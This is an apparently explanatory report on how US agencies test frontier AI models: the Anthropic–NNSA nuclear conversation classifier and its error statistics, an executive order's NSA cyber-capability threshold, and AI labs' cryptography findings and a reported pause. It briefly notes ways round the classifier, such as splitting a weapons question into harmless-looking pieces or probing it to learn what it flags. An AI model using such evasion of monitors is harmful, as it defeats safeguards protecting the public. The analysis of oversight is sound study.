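Anthropic and the NNSA tested the filter on invented prompts, because Anthropic did not want to give customers' conversations to a weapons agency and the NNSA could not share classified material. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gave the number as more than 300.

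Each prompt had an expected label, harmful or benign. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using the agency's comments and repeated the cycle.

In what Anthropic called preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries, passed the other 5.2 per cent as benign, and flagged none of the harmless prompts. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct, which the company's announcement rounded to 96 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) at first described the 5.2 per cent as harmless conversations wrongly flagged, but later corrected this.

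Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but the percentages allow an estimate. Every error was a missed harmful prompt. The errors made up 3.8 per cent of all prompts and 5.2 per cent of the harmful ones, so harmful prompts must have been about 73 per cent of the total (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If the three published figures describe a single set of slightly more than 300 prompts, these numbers fit:

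| Expected label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Benign | 0 | 85 | 85 |

The totals could be off by a few either way, but the filter's perfect record on harmless conversations still seems to be based on fewer than a hundred prompts.

There are also reasons to expect worse results outside the test. The NNSA wrote both the list behind the classifier and the examples from which the test prompts were developed. A real bad actor might approach the subject in a way that neither covered. In its account, Anthropic also does not mention setting aside prompts for a final test after it had finished refining the classifier. If its figures come from prompts it had used to improve the classifier, they make the classifier look somewhat better than it is.

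### What zero false alarms can show

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a fraction p of harmless prompts like those in the test. The chance that it passes one such prompt correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n of them in a row, if they are independent, is (1 − p)^n. A value of p is hard to believe if it would make a perfect run very unlikely, and by convention "very unlikely" means a chance below 5 per cent. The highest believable value therefore satisfies

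(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

With 85 harmless prompts, the upper bound on the classifier's false-alarm rate is 3/85, or about 3.5 per cent. The true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out one false alarm in every 30 harmless conversations of the same kind. If all of the roughly 300 prompts had been harmless, the bound would still have been about 1 per cent.

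Anthropic wrote that its result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". Eighty-five prompts are too few to support such a broad claim. The detection rate, 219 out of 231, is better established, with a standard 95 per cent interval of about 91 to 97 per cent, though again only for prompts like those in the test.

### Why rare dangers produce many false alarms

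A false-alarm rate that sounds low can still swamp the people reviewing the flags, because very few of Claude's users are trying to build a bomb. Nobody has published the real proportion, so the inputs to the following calculation are assumptions chosen for illustration:

- 1 conversation in 100,000 is concerning
- the classifier detects 95 per cent of concerning conversations
- it wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless ones

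Out of 100,000 conversations, one is concerning, and the classifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching it. It also wrongly flags about 500 of the harmless ones. On average, that is about 530 false alarms for each concerning conversation it catches. A reviewer who opened a flagged conversation at random would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding a real problem.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000 just for false alarms to equal true ones. By the rule of three, Anthropic would have to test the filter on more than 300,000 harmless conversations without a false alarm to demonstrate a rate that low.

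The high number of false alarms comes mostly from assuming that the 0.5 per cent rate applies to all traffic. Most people ask Claude about code, homework or recipes, which a nuclear classifier should rarely flag. Suppose instead that 1 conversation in 1,000 concerns nuclear matters and that false alarms arise only among those. The same 100,000 conversations would then include 99 harmless nuclear ones, which would produce about half a false alarm for each true one, or about four at the 3.5 per cent bound. The burden on reviewers therefore depends heavily on how often the classifier flags conversations unrelated to nuclear matters, and Anthropic has not published that rate.

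### What happened in live traffic

Anthropic deployed the classifier on a percentage of Claude traffic as an experimental addition to its safeguards. The company describes flagging and reviewing conversations but does not mention cutting them off.

Real conversations were more varied than the invented ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic caught these errors with hierarchical summarization, a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together. The extra context showed that the users were discussing current events.

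A second step of this kind can reduce the false alarms calculated above to a manageable number. If it dismissed 99 per cent of false alarms and no true ones, the number of false alarms for each true one would fall from 530 to about five. But it can only review what the classifier has flagged, so it would miss someone who splits a weapons question into harmless-looking pieces, none of which triggers a flag.

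Anthropic's evidence that the classifier catches real attempts comes from its own red teamers. Some of them, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts as part of their routine work, and the classifier flagged those prompts. This was a fair blind test, since the people who built the classifier did not write the prompts. Still, the red teamers were professionals writing prompts meant to look dangerous. Anthropic has not reported catching a customer who was trying to build a weapon, and it can't easily count the dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

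### Whether knowledge is the obstacle

The most common criticism of the project is that it guards information, which isn't the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. The basic science is eighty years old, and much of it is published. A would-be builder mostly lacks plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a chatbot can't supply.

Part of the AI industry accepts much of this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) summarises workshops that the Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. It identifies access to high-quality nuclear material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor, and suggests that strengthening security at nuclear sites may be more useful than concentrating on what AI models can do.

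The workshops did not assess the value of design knowledge, however. Participants said at the start that progress on the subject was difficult without highly classified information. The Forum therefore turned to earlier stages, namely the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities. Its conclusion is much stronger evidence about how terrorists might get plutonium than about how far a model could help someone who already had it.

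Governments are the most likely to be in that position. A state with reactors or an enrichment plant may be able to make the material but lack experience in designing a weapon. Anthropic's danger levels treat state programs separately. The lower threshold concerns serious help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and the higher one concerns substantial help to "moderately-resourced state programs". But the risk from governments is a better argument for testing models than for filtering conversations, because a government that wanted AI help with a bomb could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no company would see the questions.

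AI might also help someone get the material. The Forum's experts worried that a model could piece together public information about a site's layout and suppliers, refine a plan of attack, or write convincing messages to deceive staff. The civilian nuclear industry has long published a lot about its operations, and publishing it was safer when people had to request documents one at a time and read them all.

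Anthropic's classifier would probably miss a plan to rob a nuclear store. The NNSA wrote its indicators to identify conversations about weapons development, and a plan like this resembles a plan to rob any well-guarded building. The Forum found it difficult to identify nuclear knowledge that is harmful in itself, apart from the wider threat to critical infrastructure. If getting nuclear material is the main obstacle to building a weapon, general safeguards against hacking and attack planning may do more good than a nuclear filter.

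The critics are right that the classifier's detection rate is weak evidence of how much it reduces the chance of a nuclear explosion. But the classifier probably costs little to run, and a small reduction in that chance is worth something, so their criticisms don't make it a mistake.

### A danger the public cannot check

Khlaaf objects that a model without access to nuclear secrets has none to reveal. This is harder to settle because the NNSA hasn't published what Claude told its testers. The classifier's existence doesn't settle it, since the testers may have written the list because Claude's answers alarmed them, or may have seen only textbook physics and written it as a precaution against later models.

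Readers of the announcement will tend to assume the first. This suits the company because a model that worries nuclear weapons scientists sounds very capable, and AI developers were competing for government contracts at the time.

Building a filter as a precaution is reasonable. The models of 2026 are far more capable than Claude 3 Sonnet, and a developer that waited for public proof of danger before building a filter might build it too late. But outsiders cannot judge from this argument how urgent the danger is or whether this particular filter adequately addresses it.

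The NNSA also has a reason to withhold reassuring results. If it announced that one model had revealed nothing sensitive and then declined to comment on the next, people would infer that the second model had revealed something. Staying silent about every model prevents that inference, but it also leaves the public unable to tell a real danger from an imagined one.

An auditor without a security clearance could measure how often the classifier flags harmless conversations, which the public can't check today. The auditor could write thousands of conversations about coursework, cancer treatment, power stations and the history of the Manhattan Project, run them through the classifier and count the flags. If it flagged none of 3,000, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would fall from about 3.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Anthropic would have to limit what the auditor learned about the classifier's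 boundary, but reporting a single error rate would reveal very little. Measuring how many dangerous conversations the classifier misses is harder, because someone has to know which questions are dangerous.

### Companies and nuclear secrets

Khlaaf has also objected to private companies gaining access to nuclear knowledge. In the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies lack the expertise to recognise nuclear secrets or to manage their misuse. They add that a model trained on sensitive data may absorb it, and that attackers can sometimes extract training data just by observing a model's predictions. They criticise projects that feed nuclear data to commercial models, including OpenAI's work with the national laboratories and AI tools for drafting reactor licence documents, but do not discuss Anthropic's classifier.

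The classifier project carries less of this risk because information mostly moved from Anthropic to the government. Anthropic's model went into a government environment, and the agency gave the company a list written to be safe to share, so nobody had to train Claude on weapons data.

Some risk remains because the classifier is built from sensitive guidance, and a determined user might work out what it flags by trying many questions. Quiet monitoring makes this harder than blocking would, because the user doesn't learn which questions were flagged. Each additional company that receives the list is also another place it could leak from.

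The AI Now Institute's warning applies more directly to the rest of the NNSA's dealings with AI companies. After President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up science with AI, in November 2025, the NNSA asked developers and others for ideas on classified AI development and on preparing data for AI training. One of its stated aims was to develop nuclear weapons faster. If the NNSA trains models on its own secrets, Khlaaf's first objection would not apply to them, because they would have nuclear secrets to reveal.

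### Other developers

OpenAI has the most visible relationship with the NNSA's laboratories after Anthropic, but the two companies' projects have different purposes. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, as a shared resource for researchers at the NNSA's Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network, and the NNSA has since confirmed that researchers can use the models on a classified system. In December 2025, OpenAI also signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department of Energy that covers scientific work such as fusion research.

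These projects let weapons scientists use AI, whereas Anthropic's let them test whether AI was dangerous in other people's hands. The two purposes can overlap. Los Alamos says that its earlier work with OpenAI improved AI safety and assessed o1's reasoning abilities. Scientists who use a model every day on classified problems will also learn a good deal about what information it can provide. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any nuclear misuse test or a filter like Anthropic's.

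Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have testing agreements with CAISI, and nuclear specialists from its joint taskforce may well take part in the tests. Even when a model is tested before release, building a filter for customers' conversations is still up to its developer.

Anthropic promised to share its approach to the classifier through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool, but Anthropic's own announcement described a blueprint for building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", so any company that follows it would also need the agency's time.

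There is little public evidence that anyone else has adopted a classifier like Anthropic's. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard and linked to Anthropic's work, but it named no other member that had built one. It listed shared tests that need no classified information as future work. A member could have adopted the classifier without saying so, since the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page warns that publications on the subject can be hazardous and promises to release material only after expert review.

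### The break with the government

On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to PBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026). The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement. The dispute did not concern the classifier. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) reported that Trump gave agencies six months to phase the technology out. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

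The order did not stop Anthropic from using the classifier, which runs on the company's own servers and relies on a list of indicators it already had. It threatened the testing of new models more, because the NNSA has to use Claude to red team it in a Top Secret environment, and a strict reading of the order would forbid that even though the purpose is to find dangers. Without further tests, the indicators would gradually go out of date as new models became able to help in ways that the 2024 testers never saw.

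CAISI's separate agreement with Anthropic remained in effect after the order, until at least May 2026. The NNSA's specialists could therefore still have had access to Claude through the joint taskforce, but it is unclear whether they have resumed testing it for nuclear risks.

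## The NSA's secret threshold for cyber capabilities

The NNSA tests Claude under an arrangement with one company, but cyber capabilities are covered by a general procedure, which President Trump set out in Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The NSA measures a model's cyber capabilities. If the model passes a secret threshold, its developer may give the government early access, then release the model to a few chosen organisations before releasing it to everyone else. Under the order, all of this is voluntary. Reporters have since described a firmer approach by the government, mostly citing anonymous sources.

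### What prompted the order

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) was a response to Claude Mythos, the model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release, though the order names no company or model. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever gets it first. A hospital can use it to find and fix flaws in its network, but a criminal can use it to find the same flaws and break in. Never releasing the model would deny the hospital that help, while releasing it to everyone on the same day would let criminals start looking for flaws as soon as the hospital does. Trump's order tries to give defenders a head start.

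A draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order allows up to 30. The difference is large for a developer with competitors abroad. An unnamed source told Reuters in December that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). On that estimate, a developer that held a finished model back for the full 90 days would have lost its lead. (This is an anonymous person's account of other people's estimates, so it can't bear much weight.)

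The Congressional Research Service warned that the shorter, 30-day review might not give agencies enough time to identify a model's risks. However, President Biden's memorandum had also given the NNSA 30 days for its initial evaluations, so the period is not obviously unreasonable.

### The benchmark and the threshold

Section 3(a) directs agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The tasks might include finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, and moving from one machine to the next in a simulated company network. Trump left the choice of tasks to the agencies.

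The threshold is the level of performance at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order does not otherwise define the term.

A developer could know the threshold and still not know which side of it a model falls on, because the score depends on how the testers run the test. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a practice network on any one attempt. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

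1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

If the threshold were "breaks in more often than not", this model would fall well below it with one attempt and well above it with ten. The tools and time that testers give the model can also affect the result. Officials are to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn its result without learning the rule used to reach it.

The agencies also have to "maintain" the process, which lets them move the threshold as models improve. They have strong reason to do so, since a threshold fixed in mid-2026 might soon cover every new model on the market. But a developer whose model wasn't flagged in September can't assume that a similar one will also escape flagging in the spring.

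Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model. Tests for nuclear, chemical and biological risks depend on the separate arrangements with CAISI and the NNSA. Even the cyber boundary is uncertain, because Trump did not define "advanced cyber capabilities". Breaking into a network clearly counts, but discovering new mathematics that weakens encryption may not. Within months, the NSA was more worried about that mathematical capability than any other.

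### Who decides

The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security are jointly responsible for building the benchmark and the voluntary framework. War acts through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security acts through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Treasury has reason to be involved because banks are prime targets for hackers, and another part of the order has it help form a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The three departments must consult the White House Chief of Staff, through the National Cyber Director; the President's national science adviser; and the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST.

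The Director of the NSA alone makes the decision about the threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials, but does not need their agreement. The Commerce Department is not on this list, so NIST, the Commerce agency that runs the civilian testing office, is guaranteed a say in designing the benchmark but not in the decision that follows from it.

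Read literally, clause (a) has the NSA's director determine the threshold but does not specify which official decides whether a particular model has passed it. Under clause (b), developers take that question to "the Federal Government". Since the director also has the leading role in the benchmark, the same person probably makes both decisions in practice, and critics object to one official setting and applying a standard.

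### Early access and trusted partners

Clause (b) describes a framework through which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and permitted use. Trump also listed "insider-risk", the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model. The Congressional Research Service observed that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also warned that participating companies might face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results.

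The 30-day period ends at the release to trusted partners, such as companies that operate critical infrastructure, not at the public release. Section 3 sets no minimum or maximum time between the two releases, so a developer could give its partners a head start of six months or only a few hours.

Covered status is partly a sign that a model is useful. In Section 2, Trump told CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. His examples were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A model below the threshold isn't worth rushing to these organizations. The choice of partners also has commercial consequences, because a bank with early access can secure its systems while its competitors wait. Section 3 contains no criteria for choosing partners beyond the general aims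 of secure innovation and stronger infrastructure.

### The bar on licensing

Clause (c) bars reading Section 3 as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing an AI model. An official therefore could not cite the section to require a developer to get the NSA's permission before releasing a model.

But clause (c) limits only what officials can do under Section 3. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so officials could still act under any other power that allowed it. By 9 July, when the Congressional Research Service published its analysis, the administration had already made Anthropic suspend access to a model. The Service named neither the model nor the legal power used, and suggested that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme.

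### One model's route to release

An imaginary developer, Halyard, is training a model called Heron. If everyone followed Section 3, Heron's progress might look like this (the dates are invented).

| Step | Can the public see it? | Can Halyard decline? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: Halyard notices that Heron is unusually good at hacking and contacts the government | No | Yes |
| 8 March: Halyard lets the NSA run its benchmark on Heron | No | Yes |
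| 20 March: the NSA's director, after consulting the other officials, treats Heron as a covered frontier model | No | No, but the label alone imposes no duties |
| 25 March: officials give Halyard the result and as much of the assessment as they think appropriate | No | Nothing to decline |
| 1 April: Halyard opens Heron to government testers for 30 days | No | Yes, or it can offer fewer days |
| 15 April: Halyard and officials choose a bank, a power company and a software maker as trusted partners | Only if someone announces it | Yes |
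| 1 May: Halyard releases Heron to the partners, which start mending the flaws it finds | Only if someone announces it | Yes |
| 1 July: Halyard releases Heron to the public | Yes | Yes, and it chooses the date |

The benchmark run on 8 March is partly guesswork. Clause (b) provides for government access only to models that are already covered, yet the NSA can hardly tell whether a model is covered without some access to it. Developers might run part of the benchmark themselves, but the NSA would then have to show them classified tasks.

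Suppose the testers discover on 20 April that Heron can shut down a regional power grid. Section 3 only lets them tell Halyard. Halyard could then retrain the model, delay it, or release it on 1 May as planned to its partners, which might not include the grid operator.

Halyard could also have said nothing in March. The NSA might then not have examined Heron until after the public release, when criminals could examine it too and the head start would have been lost. The Congressional Research Service identified this as a gap in the scheme, which works only if the major developers join it.

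### Practice since August

The agencies had until 1 August to complete the benchmark and the framework. They finished the framework, but the administration has refused to publish it. On 5 August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers were complaining about an "ad-hoc" strategy. It also reported that tech giants were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. A company that wants those contracts can decline to join a voluntary scheme, but it has to consider whether declining could put them at risk.

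By the end of August the testing programme had begun. DiMolfetta reported on 27 August that a top NSA official wanted access to "all" AI models. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

The NSA official's wish for access to "all" models goes well beyond the order, which provides 30 days of access only to covered models. The NSA does have a reason to ask, because a threshold can sort only models that somebody has measured, and a developer may not realise that its model is good enough at hacking to need measuring. The wish also suggests that the official did not already have access to every model.

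On 6 December, VandeHei made the boldest claim about the NSA's practice when he reported that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He also wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and he compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

If this is accurate, the voluntary text poorly describes what happens in practice. But VandeHei named no model, company or official, and did not describe his sources beyond mentioning a week spent in Washington and San Francisco. His wording could also describe very different events. Officials might have advised a developer to hold a model back, and the developer agreed. They might have used some other legal power, as they presumably did against Anthropic. Or they might have "rejected" a model only for the government's own use, as any customer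 may.

There is some reason to believe VandeHei's general account. He approves of the NSA's role, calling it "smart, proactive thinking", so he was not exaggerating to attack it. The Anthropic suspension, the only case in which a company is named, shows that the administration was willing to force a company to comply. It may be one of the "several" VandeHei mentions. His claim that the NSA is the only federal agency capable of red-teaming top models is less convincing, because CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

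The scheme appears to be voluntary in law but somewhat less so in practice. How much less depends on what happens to a developer that refuses early access under Section 3, and no such refusal is publicly known.

### What the labs told the NSA

The best-documented example of the NSA's influence concerns research into breaking encryption. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest systems, a computer multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes. Multiplying the primes takes a fraction of a second, but recovering them from the product would take ordinary computers an impractically long time by any published method. Elliptic curve cryptography, also widely used, relies on a different hard problem.

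A sufficiently large quantum computer could solve both problems. NIST has therefore issued standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. Moving the world's computers to the new standards is slow, and before this autumn many organisations thought they had years to do it.

According to VandeHei, private conversations about a nearer threat began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not yet broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

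The two main companies have since confirmed part of this. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies wrote that they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

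A weakness in this sense can be serious without being usable. For example, if a hypothetical cipher took 2^112 steps to break, a new method that took 2^90 would be about four million times faster, which would astonish cryptographers. But 2^90 is still more than a billion billion billion steps. An attacker with a billion computers, each performing a billion steps a second, would need about 39 years to read one message. The next improvement might cut that to a week, but nobody can say in advance whether there will be one. If the labs' discoveries were roughly of this kind, both the alarm and the reassurance that followed make sense, but the public has no figures to check this.

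### The week of warnings

On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. It was separate from the secret discoveries but easy to confuse with them. There were also rumours that AI was about to settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. A positive answer could undermine most encryption.

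In its public warning on Wednesday 2 December, the NSA advised everyone who owns, operates or supplies national security systems to immediately speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduced the text, which credited AI companies with disclosing "recent discoveries" that affect cryptography now in use. The agency wrote that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A message sent today may therefore be at risk from a method that becomes practical in 2030, if its contents still matter then.

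The agency had its own deadline approaching. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a requirement under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems, was due to take effect on 1 January. But VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected, and that all three welcomed it.

On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to upgrade. British officials confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery and said it posed no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that he and his colleagues had been briefed but could not yet give all the details, and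 that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

Readers who saw only one of these messages could reasonably have concluded either that their bank was about to be robbed or that little had happened. Caputo and colleagues reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the severity. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography to establish ownership, fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. By Saturday, an unnamed US official had told Axios that people did not need to hoard food.

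Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm things down with their joint statement of 5 December. They wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and were not an immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. They promised to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and their critical systems sooner. The White House circulated the statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the administration's AI task force, who called on the companies to "act responsibly".

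Prince had already given the public a rough idea of the targets, and the companies narrowed the possibilities a little more by ruling out the post-quantum standards. Much less is publicly known about the methods.

### The reported request to pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The NSA also wanted the companies to confine any later work to a small, dedicated team that would coordinate closely with the agency.

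Two unnamed sources then told Reuters that Google had paused too. They said Google's cryptography research had more or less stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reported a request from the administration but wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

Three news organisations report that the government asked for a pause. This is decent evidence, but weaker than three independent accounts, because the reporters may have talked to some of the same people.

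Public statements are consistent with a pause but do not confirm one. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they were strengthening safeguards on both their internal and commercial models to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but did not mention a request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further on a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He said the government had "correctly" decided that it should settle how such work is done and "who sees what when". He would have had little reason to endorse government control over the research if the government had not sought any.

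On 8 December the NSA denied reports that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the same day that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The denial does not rule out such a request, because an agency that had asked three companies to stop one line of work could still maintain that it was not slowing AI as a whole.

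### Whether a pause helps

The case for a pause is mainly about theft. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on cracking encryption. The labs are responsible for their own security, and even an unfinished attack on the world's encryption would be very valuable to a thief. If the labs do less of this work before everyone has upgraded their encryption, there will be less to steal during the period when theft would do the most damage.

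A pause does not, however, slow a foreign laboratory that makes the same discoveries with its own models. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Anthropic and OpenAI made a milder version of the argument in their joint statement, citing Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Cryptographers come to trust a system because capable people have tried to break it and failed. If researchers stop using the most capable American models for this testing, defenders may learn of the next weakness from an attacker.

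One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If China is only 90 days behind, that would be most of the American lead in this field.

How worthwhile the pause is depends on how close the labs were to a practical attack and how well they guard their results, neither of which outsiders can see. A short pause while the companies secure their servers is easy to defend. The case for pausing gets weaker with each month, as foreign models catch up and work goes undone, including fixes that defenders could have been making.

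### The rules under discussion

The NSA is also considering more lasting measures, according to Reuters' two sources. People in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work would need a US security clearance. The NSA would get the first look at any significant finding from AI-assisted code-breaking, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The sources said the agency had shared these proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them.

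A clearance requirement would be a large change for companies that employ foreign experts around the world. They would have to seek exemptions or reserve the work for Americans. One source said some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to read their own work because it had been classified. Governments often require clearances for contractors on secret projects, but they have rarely required them for theoretical science. Reuters described the idea as potentially the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed.

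Executive Order 14409 would give the NSA little help in imposing such rules, because Section 3 covers models and their release, not who may do mathematics with them. The classification system is not an obvious route either. Cryptography has no equivalent of the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons, and Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produced by or for it. A proof that a company's model finds on the company's own servers would not ordinarily qualify. It might if the company did the work for the NSA, and the small team that the agency reportedly asked for, working closely with the agency, could be a step in that direction.

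## What secret knowledge adds to a test

The NNSA and the NSA both test models with knowledge that outsiders lack. A cleared reviewer may know which of a model's answers are right, which steps in making a weapon actually stop people, and who is trying to make one. The reviewer also has legal permission to ask questions that a company's staff would be unwise to ask. A test of bomb design needs a different mix of knowledge and permission than a test of hacking does, and people without clearances can supply some of what is needed.

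### Knowing which answers are right

Suppose a tester asks how a metal behaves under extreme pressure, and the model replies with a number. A university physicist can compare the number with published experiments, but those may only narrow the answer to a range. A weapons scientist who has seen classified measurements may know whether the number is correct.

A tester without the secret measurements may mistake a model's confident invention for a real secret and report a danger that doesn't exist. The developer may then block a good deal of ordinary physics. The tester may also dismiss a correct answer because it disagrees with an old textbook. This is worse, because the model then goes on sale without anyone realising it can reveal the secret.

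The advantage of secret knowledge mostly disappears when a computer can check the answer. Nobody needs a classified answer key, for example, to see that a model has broken into a network. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), UK AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review and whose builders had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it with their cyber safeguards switched off.

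### Knowing where people get stuck

Making a weapon takes many steps, and a group that fails at any essential one has no weapon. Its chance of finishing is the product of its chances at each step, given that it has completed the earlier ones:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

In a hypothetical case, a group must complete three steps, and its chances of success at each are 90, 80 and 5 per cent, so P, its chance of completing all three, is 3.6 per cent. One model raises the first chance from 90 to 99 per cent, which lifts P only to about 4 per cent. Another raises the third from 5 to 10 per cent, which doubles P to 7.2 per cent. But the first model would score as more dangerous on a benchmark that averaged performance over the steps, because it adds nine percentage points to one step and the second adds five.

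The tester has to know which step is hardest for an attacker. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, recommends that evaluators identify the bottleneck a model removes or weakens, and what the attacker already has without the model. Published research tends to describe what worked, but governments that have built weapons have records of what went wrong, and intelligence services may know why foreign programmes stalled.

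Some obstacles, such as the need for nuclear material, are public knowledge. Classified experience is more useful for ranking the obstacles that remain once someone has the material.

### Knowing who is trying

Uplift depends on the person receiving it. A model that greatly helps a beginner may offer nothing to a professional, or the reverse. If an intelligence service learns that a group has two trained chemists and a workshop but keeps failing at purification, testers can measure how much a model helps a chemist with purification. Without that information, testers have to imagine an attacker, and their result may depend heavily on which one they imagine.

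This kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly. An intelligence service also knows most about the groups it has already found, so a test built around them could miss a lone graduate student whom nobody has noticed.

### Permission to ask

An uncleared physicist who questions a model about bomb design has a legal reason to stop as soon as the answers become good, because the next one might contain Restricted Data. Red teaming relies on follow-up questions, so the test may end just when the model starts to be dangerous. A cleared team on an approved network can keep asking.

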